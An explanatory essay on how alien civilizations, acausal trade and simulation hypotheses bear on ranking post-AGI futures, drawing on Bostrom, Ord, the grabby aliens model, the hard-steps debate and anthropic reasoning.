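# How extraterrestrial civilizations, distant trading partners and simulators bear on the ranking of futures after AGI

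## The usual ranking of futures after AGI, and four ways outsiders could alter it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the intellectual work that people can do. Philosophers and AI researchers who think about the very long run compare the futures that could follow AGI, asking which would be best, which would be worst, and by how much. Their answers bear on which disasters people should work hardest to prevent. Most writers make the comparison as if intelligence had arisen only on Earth. If other civilizations exist, or if someone outside our world is simulating it, the ranking could be different.

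Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and those humans would endorse on reflection. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. "Earth-originating" intelligent life includes machines as well as people. His later paper, *Existential Risk*, refers to the potential for desirable development, which makes it clearer that an AI's spread across the galaxies could still count as a catastrophe.

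### How much of the universe Earth could reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds our galaxy together with the fifty or so others in the Local Group, but the distances between such groups keep growing. A signal that leaves Earth today will therefore pass fewer new galaxies with each billion years of travel, and it will never reach some galaxies at all.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the limit is 16.5 billion light years away in every direction, measured in today's distances. He calls the region inside it the affectable universe, or more plainly, the reachable universe. The observable universe, everything whose light or other signals could have reached us by now, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the reachable universe is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the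 observable universe by volume. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* gives the same figure. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

Those figures assume travel at the speed of light. The distance a fleet could reach is proportional to its speed, and the volume to the cube of its speed, so a fleet travelling at a steady 10% of light speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter. Starting late would lose much less than travelling slowly. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, but that is only one part in five billion of the total, and Ord estimates that waiting 50 million years would lose about 1%.

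All of this depends on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy has a constant density and makes the universe's expansion accelerate. If the expansion turned out not to accelerate, Earth could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Ord doubts that this would give anyone unlimited territory, because in a large enough universe other civilizations would arise, however rarely, and their territories would eventually surround ours.

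### Four outcomes for Earth

Four outcomes are enough to test most of the arguments about outsiders:

- **Aligned expansion.** Earth-originating intelligence spreads through space and pursues goals that humans would endorse on reflection.
- **Misaligned expansion.** An AI made on Earth takes control, spreads through space and pursues goals that humans would not endorse.
- **Staying home.** Civilization survives but never spreads far beyond the solar system.
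- **Extinction without a successor.** Humanity dies out and leaves no AI or other civilization to spread from Earth.

An AI that killed everyone and then settled the galaxy would count as misaligned expansion, because the AI is itself a successor. The two kinds of expansion differ more in the travellers' goals than in who travels. Machines would probably make the trip in either case, because ships would have to last for millions of years between galaxy groups, which Ord thinks would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

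Extinction and misaligned expansion are both existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition. Staying at home permanently arguably is too, since it forgoes nearly all of humanity's potential. Grouping the three together matters little if the rest of the universe is empty, but it matters more if other civilizations exist, because the three outcomes leave them very different amounts of room.

### The ranking in an empty universe

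If nobody else exists within reach, and the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, Bostrom's arithmetic more or less fixes the ranking. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars, and supposed that ten billion biological humans could live around an average one. That makes 10²³ people at a time. Digital minds would raise the number enormously. If a star can power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain needs at most 10¹⁷, one star could run at least 10²⁵ minds. These are rough guesses about technology that nobody has built, but Bostrom's point depends only on the numbers being huge, and the reachable universe has at least a hundred million times as many stars as his supercluster.

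Aligned expansion therefore ranks first by a very large margin. Staying home ranks second, with one star instead of 10²¹ or more. Extinction adds no value after the last death. Misaligned expansion is also worth about zero if the AI fills its galaxies with things that have neither positive nor negative value.

That proviso is an assumption, and the ranking is sensitive to it. If the AI's projects involved great numbers of suffering minds, misaligned expansion would rank below extinction. If they were even a billionth as good as aligned expansion, misaligned expansion would beat staying home by a factor of about a trillion (a billionth of 10²¹ stars is 10¹² stars). Second place is therefore much less secure than first. On the scale of galaxies, a civilization that stays home barely differs from no civilization, so any consideration that operates on that scale can change its rank.

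Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space quickly. Even on his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so never expanding is far worse than expanding late. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord's later figure, a loss of 1% of the reachable volume for 50 million years of waiting, would justify an even longer delay. Later writers have mostly dropped Bostrom's emphasis on delay. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use the phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion.

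Bostrom argues that the ranking holds on any view, strictly utilitarian or not, that gives significant weight to the total good across separate lives and does not discount the future too steeply. Such a view can also value friendship, beauty or noble character. The ranking does assume that the lives are worth living, which he considers a modest assumption for such a capable civilization. Someone who expects expansion to spread more misery than happiness would reverse the ranking.

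The order also rests on two premises about outsiders. The first is that any galaxy Earth doesn't settle stays empty and goes to waste. The second is that nothing Earth does affects anyone elsewhere. Ord states that his limits describe what a civilization could achieve in an otherwise lifeless universe. Bostrom grants in a footnote that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that other civilizations will not have colonized much of it before Earth's ships arrive.

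The rivals in Bostrom's footnote arrive early and only reduce how much of the universe Earth could settle. If they left Earth a twentieth of the reachable universe, aligned expansion would still be worth more than 10¹⁹ times as much as staying home. Rivals who arrived late and settled whatever Earth had left free would disrupt the ranking more, because they would give value or disvalue to the outcomes in which Earth does nothing.

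### Four kinds of outside influence

Grabby civilizations expand fast, last a long time, and prevent new civilizations like ours from arising in the space they hold. They might eventually reach many of the stars that Earth-originating intelligence never reaches, in which case extinction on Earth would leave those stars for another civilization to use.

A civilization expanding from Earth might meet another and fight over a border or trade across it, and either would change how much good each gets out of its territory. According to Ord, a civilization that starts expanding now must be within 33 billion light years of Earth, twice the radius of the reachable universe, to affect anything that we can also affect. One that started earlier could come from farther away.

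Others could respond to what they predict we would do. An agent too distant ever to exchange a signal with Earth might still work out what people or AIs here would do, and act kindly toward their interests on the condition that they would act the same way toward it. Philosophers call this acausal trade. In the version in Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), distant powers control places that people here care about, and what they do there depends on their models of how people here act.

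The simulation argument gives some reason to think that we may be living in a computer simulation made by a more advanced civilization. If so, the distant galaxies might not be there to settle, or the simulators might end the simulation before anyone arrived. Bostrom notes that they might also not intervene, if the purpose of the simulation requires it.

These outsiders may overlap. Bostrom's "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. His candidates include galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences and gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in several independent ways.

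### Keeping the accounts

One identity keeps track of where each influence enters:

> Value of an outcome = value made in the space Earth takes + value others make in the space left to them + effects on agents elsewhere.

In an otherwise empty universe, only the value created in Earth's own space is nonzero. Settlers who arrive later add value in the space left to them. Contact can change what both sides do with their space, acausal trade works largely through effects on agents elsewhere, and a simulation may limit how much space there is to take. The identity leaves out beings that nothing on Earth affects. On a total view, they add the same amount to every outcome and so cannot change the ranking, but under some other theories of value they do not simply cancel out.

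| Outcome | Value made in the space Earth takes | Space left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | Vast | Whatever Earth does not take |
| Misaligned expansion | About zero, by stipulation | Whatever the AI does not take |
| Staying home | One solar system's worth | Nearly all of it |
| Extinction without a successor | None | All of it |

The ranking of futures depends partly on what aliens would do with the space that Earth doesn't take. Let *s* be the volume that Earth takes if it expands, *v* the value that Earth-originating intelligence would make in each unit of that volume, and *a* the value that aliens would make in each unit. Let *q*, the counterfactual share, be the fraction of *s* that aliens would take if Earth did not expand. Expansion then adds *sv* but prevents aliens from making *sqa*, for a net gain of *s*(*v* − *qa*). Multiplying this by *p*, the chance that life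 from Earth survives long enough to expand, gives *sp*(*v* − *qa*), the formula that *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) uses for the expected value of the far future.

Setting *q* to zero gives the usual ranking. If aliens would take some of the space and do some good with it, *q* and *a* are both positive, and a valueless misaligned expansion (*v* = 0) scores −*sqa*. It then ranks last instead of tying with extinction, because it crowds out something better. Aligned expansion ranks below extinction only if *qa* exceeds *v*. Since *q* cannot be more than 1, aliens would have to make better use of each galaxy than a civilization whose goals humans endorse. Staying home remains slightly ahead of extinction because it leaves aliens practically the same territory and adds the value of a solar system.

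The formula assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that twice the space is twice as good. It also has no term for agents elsewhere. Finnveden is unsure how far the results carry over to moral theories in which extra resources have diminishing value.

### Whose welfare counts

An impartial view gives equal weight to equal welfare, regardless of who has it or where they live. Someone who holds this view counts all three parts of the identity and considers a flourishing alien galaxy as good as a flourishing human one. Whether aliens would in fact flourish is a separate question. Finnveden points out that if there are no objective moral truths, a human evaluator has some reason to expect less of aliens, because other humans are more likely to share the evaluator's values. An impartial person can accept this and set *a* well below *v* as a forecast of what aliens would build.

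A human-partial view counts only how things go for humans and perhaps their descendants, so it gives no value to galaxies that aliens might settle after our extinction. Misaligned expansion still ties with extinction for last place, as long as humans lose everything in both. The gap between aligned expansion and staying home may also narrow considerably. Bostrom examines the related position that extinction is bad only for what it does to people who live anyway. If none of them could live to enjoy the settled galaxies, he says, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a disaster comparable with poverty or disease, but it would not outweigh every other concern. If some of them could live that long, the stakes for them might become astronomical again.

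Outsiders matter to someone who cares only about humans if they affect humans. They could attack humans or trade with them, reward or punish them for how they are predicted to act, or switch off the world they live in. In his cosmic host paper, Bostrom argues that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings may be morally objectionable. He adds that it may be unwise even for someone who cares only about humans, since human interests could depend on what much more powerful parties think of our behavior.

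## The grabby aliens model

How much of the universe Earth could settle, and what would happen to the rest, depends on how common expanding civilizations are and when they start. Nobody has observed one, so in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate their frequency and starting times from evidence available on Earth: the timing of major events in the history of life, today's date, and the absence of anything visibly artificial in the sky. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University.

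Much of the method comes from S. Jay Olson. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer Kipping credits Olson's 2015 paper with the first formal calculation of how civilizations would fill an expanding universe. Olson estimated how fast civilizations expand from the fact that we don't see them, and how common they are by treating humanity's date as a typical starting date. He also needed a fairly complicated function for how starting dates were spread over cosmic history. Hanson and colleagues replaced that function with a power law, which has only one extra number to estimate.

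In the grabby aliens model, a grabby civilization starts at some place and time, then expands in every direction at a constant speed shared by all such civilizations. It visibly changes the space it takes and keeps that space unless another grabby civilization displaces it. The simulation scatters 100 million possible starting points at random through a box of space and time, then deletes every point that an earlier civilization's frontier would already have passed, since no new civilization could start there. Each remaining point is the start of a grabby civilization.

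Hanson and colleagues allow that perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilizations would behave like this. They take the possibility seriously because species and cultures on Earth have tended to spread into new territory whenever they could, and because groups that spread leave more descendants than groups that don't. A few expanding civilizations would be enough to fill most of space, even if many others stayed home.

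### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If biology and stellar physics are unrelated, it is odd that evolution took about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, it fails to evolve on nearly every planet, and on the few where it succeeds, it does so within the star's lifetime, often late. Carter preferred this second explanation and proposed that evolution has to pass one or more hard steps, each with an expected waiting time much longer than a planet stays habitable.

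The mathematics is short. Let *a* be the average wait for a hard step and *T* the time available, with *a* much larger than *T*. The chance that the step happens in time is about *T*/*a*. For two steps that must happen in order, the chance is about *T*²/(2*a*₁*a*₂), because each has a small chance of happening at all and they would fall in the right order half the time. For *n* steps it is

> *Tⁿ* / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ*).

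The chance that a planet produces advanced life is proportional to *Tⁿ*, and the difficulty of the steps affects only the constant of proportionality. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long therefore has 64 times the chance.

On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the *n* steps occur as if at random within the available time *T*. The average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one are both *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard each step was. A step with an expected wait of a hundred billion years takes as long, on average, on these planets as one with an expected wait of a hundred trillion, because planets where either takes longer than *T* never produce observers.

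Cancer researchers use the same model. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each very unlikely within a lifetime. About 40% of people still develop cancer, because the body has some 30 trillion cells in which these mutations could accumulate.

Hanson and colleagues use two gaps in Earth's timeline to estimate *n*. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left before Earth becomes too hostile for it. The whole habitable window is about 5.4 billion years. Setting 5.4/(*n* + 1) equal to 0.4 gives 12.5 steps, and setting it equal to 1.1 gives 3.9. They use 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. Both estimates are loose because each comes from a single gap on a single planet.

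### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, and the smallest will last roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars stay habitable, the power law makes them far more likely to produce advanced life. With *n* = 6, a planet that is habitable for 100 billion years has a million times the chance of one that is habitable for 10 billion. Most advanced life should therefore arise around small stars in the distant future, since the universe's current age of 13.8 billion years is a tiny fraction of those stars' lifetimes.

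To see how early that makes us, Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long they last, then varied the longest time any planet can stay habitable.

| Hard steps | Longest habitable lifetime | Share of advanced life arising before today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | Under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | Under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | Under 12.4% |
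| 2 or more | Over a trillion years | Under 1% |

Even with the very tight limits on planet lifetimes in the top three rows, humanity falls in roughly the first tenth. Looser limits or more steps make us look earlier.

The calculation assumes that a civilization arising in one place has no effect on what arises elsewhere later. Hanson and colleagues drop this assumption. If some civilizations expand and soon fill the universe, most of the later civilizations in the calculation never arise, because others already occupy the places where they would have evolved. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore exist before the universe fills up, and humanity's date is fairly ordinary among such civilizations.

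This explanation works for any kind of life on any kind of planet, because a frontier stops ocean life and land life alike.

### Estimating the other two parameters

Besides *n*, the model needs a timescale and a speed. The timescale is a constant *k*, defined so that the chance of a given region having produced a grabby civilization by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)*ⁿ*, as long as no other civilization has reached it. A larger *k* means grabby civilizations are rarer.

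Hanson and colleagues estimate *k* by treating today as a random draw from the dates on which grabby civilizations start. Humanity isn't grabby, but they give it some chance of producing a grabby civilization within ten million years, a very short time on this scale. They argue that the method works even if our descendants never do so, just as someone on a strange planet who can tell from how things bounce that they could jump 1.3 meters has learned something about its gravity without jumping. They think the date determines the birth rate to within about a factor of two, at least for *n* of 3 or more. That precision depends on humanity being a typical example, and philosophers disagree about when people can reason this way from their own existence.

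The estimate of expansion speed comes from the fact that we see no alien civilizations. Suppose that a civilization started expanding *T* years ago at speed *s*, and ignore the expansion of the universe for simplicity. Its light has reached us if it started within a distance *cT* of us, where *c* is the speed of light. Its ships have reached us if it started within *sT*. We can see it and still be here only if it started between those two distances.

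If a civilization expands at speed *s*, its ships would already have reached us from a fraction (*s*/*c*)³ of the starting points whose light could have reached us. At half the speed of light, this fraction is an eighth, so civilizations from the other seven-eighths would be visible but not yet here. At 90% of light speed, the fraction is 73%, and aliens from those starting points would be here in place of us. Fast civilizations are therefore hard to see before they arrive. Slow ones would be obvious, because their territories would typically look much larger than the full moon.

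Hanson and colleagues find that our empty sky is strong evidence against expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. But this assumes that such civilizations exist. An empty sky fits just as well with a universe that has none, so the evidence for their existence has to come from how early humanity appeared.

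### What the model predicts

Over the plausible range of parameters, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe. They can do so without our noticing because we see distant galaxies as they were long ago, before anyone reached them. Each civilization will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants became grabby, they would meet another such civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

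The team gives detailed numbers for a case where *n* = 6 and civilizations expand at half the speed of light. The columns show percentiles across all grabby civilizations in the simulation.

| | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in years after the Big Bang | 9.0 billion | 15.3 billion | 21.2 billion |
| Wait until it meets another | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
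| Wait until it sees another | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the universe still empty | 1% | 32% | 83% |

Three-quarters of these starting dates are later than today, partly because the team calibrated the model's timescale using only civilizations that start with an empty sky like ours, which tend to be early.

The row of zeros means that at least three-quarters of the civilizations in this scenario can see someone else's territory from the moment they start. This is awkward for the scenario because we see none, and at most a quarter of its civilizations share that view. The team's other detailed case, with *n* = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of light speed, fits our view better because fewer than three-quarters of its civilizations see anyone at the start.

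Cosmic expansion has begun to accelerate in the last few billion years, but the model's simulations treat it as steadily slowing. This simplification probably makes the model's civilizations too large and too far apart. Hanson and colleagues found that using a more accurate expansion curve has roughly the same effect as tripling *n*: civilizations start closer together in time, their territories are smaller, and they meet sooner.

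On these numbers, a civilization from Earth could gain far less than it could in an empty universe. A territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies is between 1/200,000 and about 1/700 of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies. If the model is right, other civilizations will occupy almost all the rest, whatever happens on Earth.

### Quiet civilizations and humanity's chances

Many civilizations may never expand far, or may not last. Hanson and colleagues call these quiet, and define *R* as the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one. If every grabby civilization begins as a quiet one, each quiet one has a 1/*R* chance of becoming grabby. Multiplying the model's estimate of the number of grabby civilizations by a guess at *R* gives an estimate of the number of quiet ones.

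We should expect other civilizations near Earth only if *R* is very high. With *n* = 6, *R* must exceed about 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. It must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active there now, even if quiet civilizations last a million years each. To expect even one civilization anywhere whose signals could be reaching us, *R* must exceed a thousand. These figures assume expansion at about the speed of light; at half that speed, they fall by a factor of four or eight.

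A high *R* is discouraging because humanity is a quiet civilization, or about to become one. If we are typical and *R* is 10,000, our chance of ever expanding on a large scale is one in 10,000. Some quiet civilizations may prefer not to expand, but Hanson and colleagues think that in many of these scenarios they can't, because they have died out or become permanently limited. One of the team asked Twitter users about humanity's prospects, and the median answer implied an *R* of about 2.5. If *R* is that low, our galaxy has probably never had another civilization.

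If astronomers found signs of several quiet civilizations near us, that would be evidence of a high *R*, meaning that very few civilizations become grabby. Staying home and extinction would then be more likely, though no better or worse than before. Aligned and misaligned expansion would both be less likely, and the evidence wouldn't particularly favor either, since an AI that took over and spread across the galaxies would count as grabby whatever its goals were.

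### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge the evolutionary premise in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, arguing that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Researchers consider these steps improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once.

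The paper offers other reasons why a step might appear to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae, for example, took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they realized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, no one would know that it had happened twice. The first lineage to make a step may also fill the available niche, preventing later ones from becoming established.

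Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by changes in the environment. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, and Earth's atmosphere had almost none for the first half of the planet's history. It has had enough to support people permanently for only about the last 9% of that history. If something like humans was bound to evolve reasonably soon after that, we arrived late because geological change was slow. Carter had rejected this kind of explanation because he could think of no particular reason for evolution to have been delayed. Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it.

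Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any particular step might have been waiting for oxygen or something similar. But the big steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time life on Earth has left. Hard steps predict both patterns, and he considers the match a remarkable coincidence without them. He also argues that because the universe looks empty, if technological life evolves easily on planets like Earth, something else must stop almost all of it from expanding visibly. That barrier would have to lie between our present stage and expansion, so it would be bad news for us in the same way as a high *R*.

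The argument from spacing is weaker than it looks. According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025), the model gives very broad distributions for the timing of each step. The gaps should be equal on average over many planets, but any one planet could easily have uneven gaps. Researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidate events, so counting the spacing as a successful prediction is partly circular. Hanson's point about the empty universe is harder to answer, unless large-scale expansion is impossible or difficult to see.

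Watson's own position falls between the two. He accepts that the planet sometimes took hundreds of millions of years to respond to an evolutionary change, and he adds those delays to the model. With a total delay of Δ, the last of *n* hard steps should arrive on average at

> (*n* × habitable lifetime + Δ) / (*n* + 1).

If humans appeared 80% of the way through a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, the formula gives four hard steps with no delays, and between two and three with delays of 1.5 billion years. In the case with delays, one of the steps is the emergence of humans. Watson's best candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells.

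Two or three hard steps would put *n* near the bottom of Hanson's range. Humanity's early arrival would still be puzzling, but only if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. With no hard steps, we would lose the main reason for thinking that humanity is surprisingly early, and therefore most of the evidence that grabby civilizations exist.

The idea that a few expanding civilizations could fill the universe doesn't depend on hard steps. Kipping's model leaves them out and assumes that, once enough time has passed for life to evolve, each galaxy has the same constant chance per year of launching a wave of expansion. Even if the waves spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half of the universe would be full by now if the launch rate exceeded about one per million galaxies. At close to light speed, one per billion would be enough. Launches would have to be rarer than this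 for most of space to stay empty, though the model doesn't show that any have ever happened.

Telescopes may eventually help settle the biological dispute. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson expects them to be very rare. He cautions that some lifeless processes also produce oxygen, so astronomers should look for gases such as methane alongside it, a combination that is difficult to maintain without life.

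### Planets around red dwarfs

Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are small, dim and cool. Their planets may be poor places for life. Many probably keep one side always facing the star, flares could strip away their atmospheres, and they may receive too little ultraviolet light early on for life to start. If such planets never produce advanced life, the future contains far fewer latecomers than the power law implies, and humanity isn't so early.

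Hanson and colleagues tried weighting their calculation strongly toward larger stars, but the puzzle remained. They conclude that only ruling out small stars almost entirely would remove it. They consider that too strict, because most reasons for doubting that red dwarfs can host advanced life assume that such life must follow a path like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where most of the problems with red dwarfs would hardly matter. Some astronomers also think the problems are real but not so severe.

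Nobody knows whether a civilization could develop under water, so it is unclear how far one can rely on the possibility of ocean life. If red dwarfs are excluded, the puzzle is fairly mild even on Hanson's middle estimate. With six steps and a ten-billion-year limit, humanity could rank at around the tenth percentile, and one-in-ten events are common. With the same limit and Watson's two or three steps, there is little left to explain.

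### Would we see them?

The model assumes that grabby civilizations look obviously different from untouched space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), by an independent researcher, disputes this. It argues that civilizations with advanced AI would need few resources to send small machines to other stars, and would find it sensible to do so, as backups and archives. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed would carry about as much energy as a square kilometer of solar panels near Earth's orbit collects in a few hours. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Such an expansion might produce no large structures and very little waste heat, so an empty-looking sky would be weaker evidence that no one is expanding.

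Hanson and colleagues had already considered a version of this, in which occupied space looks only subtly different but we would still know if we were inside it. Most of the model would then hold, except for its estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand. They could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might find the edges of their territories as long circular arcs across the sky.

However, Ivliev's quiet machines might not be grabby. The deadline that explains humanity's earliness exists only if expansion prevents new civilizations from arising. A few dormant probes in each solar system wouldn't do that, and they would leave nearly all of a galaxy's matter and energy for later civilizations. In Kipping's model, the places that the waves of expansion reach need not look any different, but they stop producing observers like us, so expansion could be invisible and still set a deadline.

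Astronomers have searched for loud civilizations. One that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, which would make the galaxy unusually bright in the infrared. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which looked for such galaxies in data from NASA's WISE space telescope and found no obvious cases. This makes it less likely that slow civilizations using that much energy are common, but it does little to test for fast ones. If grabby civilizations expand at close to the speed of light, the model predicts that we would probably see none of them, so we would expect the search to find nothing whether the model is right or the universe is empty.

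A successful search would be much more informative. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that if most of the universe is already occupied and we happen to live in an unoccupied region, the best places to search are very distant galaxies, not nearby stars. It also notes that this scenario is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scales. On Hanson's figures the tension is slight, because more than half of the universe is still unoccupied, so our living in that part isn't unusual.

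## How many neighbors to expect: why the answer depends on how we reason from our own existence

The grabby aliens model treats the date when humanity appeared as a random draw from the dates when civilizations like ours appear. Whether this is valid is a question in anthropics, the study of what we should conclude from our own existence. Every civilization finds that life arose on its own planet, however rare life is, so it isn't obvious that we can learn anything from our existence about how common life is. Depending on how we reason from our existence, the same evidence can make neighbors almost certain or quite unlikely.

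### One coin, two answers

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, discusses a thought experiment that shows where people disagree. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person in a room. On tails it creates two people in separate, identical rooms. You wake up in one of these rooms, knowing all this. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

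Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, the group you count as relevantly like yourself. Someone would wake up whichever way the coin fell, so waking up is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn from all the observers who might exist, so you weight each hypothesis by how many observers like you it implies. If a fair coin toss creates one person on heads and two on tails, you could be any of three possible people. Each gets equal weight, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

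Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool here. If the machine repeats the experiment many times, how often you are right depends on whether you count tosses or people. Under his anthropic decision theory (ADT), you use the coin's ordinary odds and work out only which choice is best, given that identical people in identical rooms will choose alike.

Suppose that everyone who wakes up can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. A buyer who cares about everyone's total winnings counts two tickets if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so she should pay up to 67 cents, the same as a selfish gambler who thinks the probability of tails is 2/3. A buyer who cares about average winnings should pay no more than 50 cents. The two prices differ because the buyers care about different things, and neither buyer needs a special view about the odds.

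### From coins to stars

Finnveden applies the same reasoning to a universe of 10²² stars, roughly the number in the observable universe. He compares three hypotheses:

| One civilization per | Civilizations expected | Does an empty sky fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ stars | A trillion | Almost certainly not |
| 10²⁰ stars | 100 | Yes |
| 10³⁰ stars | One hundred-millionth | Yes |

The Sun formed fairly late, so if there were a trillion civilizations, most would have appeared before us. If travel between galaxies is possible, at least one of them would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way. If there were only a hundred, it wouldn't be surprising that none has arrived.

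The empty sky doesn't help much in choosing between the two remaining hypotheses, but SIA does. In a very large universe, there would be 10¹⁰ times as many civilizations like ours if one arose per 10²⁰ stars as if one arose per 10³⁰, so SIA favors the higher frequency by a factor of ten billion. Someone who had thought the lower frequency a million times more likely would now think the higher one ten thousand times more likely. On SSA, our existence favors neither, as long as the universe is large enough to contain somebody like us in both cases.

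Finnveden points out that under SIA, life on Earth counts as exactly the same evidence as life on a planet we had picked in advance. If we picked one planet at random and found a civilization there, we would conclude that civilizations are fairly common. The obvious objection is that nobody picked Earth in advance, and observers can only find themselves on planets that have observers.

### What we should have expected before looking

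If our existence is no evidence about how common civilizations are, the number we should expect depends on our prior beliefs. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between expecting many civilizations and seeing none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the expectation was never justified. It usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor.

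They illustrate the mistake with an invented case. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one in a billion, or about 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

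In the real calculation, the origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor. Sandberg and colleagues center their estimate on one origin of life per suitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting average is 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for our failure to detect any other civilizations, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

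The lack of any sign of other civilizations raises these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. Finding no signals from a thousand nearby stars barely changes them. The highest figures come from observing that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

The result for the observable universe depends heavily on the enormous uncertainty about the origin of life. Even with the lowest values Sandberg and colleagues allow for the other six factors, we would be alone there only if life began on fewer than one suitable planet in 100,000. Anyone confident that life begins more easily than that should reject the 38% figure. Sandberg and colleagues think nobody knows enough about how life began to be that confident, and they are probably right, because the chemistry is so uncertain.

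### As common as an empty sky allows

Finnveden starts from nearly the same uncertainties and adds SIA. To avoid favoring his own conclusion, he initially assumes that life is much rarer, with a median of one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets.

Let *f* be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilization capable of spreading between galaxies. By his calculation, such civilizations could have reached us by now from about *N* = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets. The chance that none did is (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*, or approximately *e*^(−*fN*). SIA multiplies this by *f*, because civilizations like ours are more numerous if *f* is higher. The starting estimate is nearly flat over the range that matters, so the most likely order of magnitude is where

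> *f* × *e*^(−*fN*)

is largest. That happens at *f* = 1/*N*, or about one planet in 17 quadrillion.

At that frequency, we would expect about one civilization to have reached us already. SIA therefore favors life being about as common as it can be without making the empty sky surprising. In Finnveden's simulation of civilizations spreading at 80% of the speed of light, others had on average already taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrived, and they would eventually have reached most of the rest.

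Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about anthropics and the evolution of intelligence, accepted the estimate to within a few orders of magnitude but doubted the specific numbers. He thought Finnveden should have let more of his assumptions vary, such as when planets became suitable for life, since our late arrival is some evidence about that.

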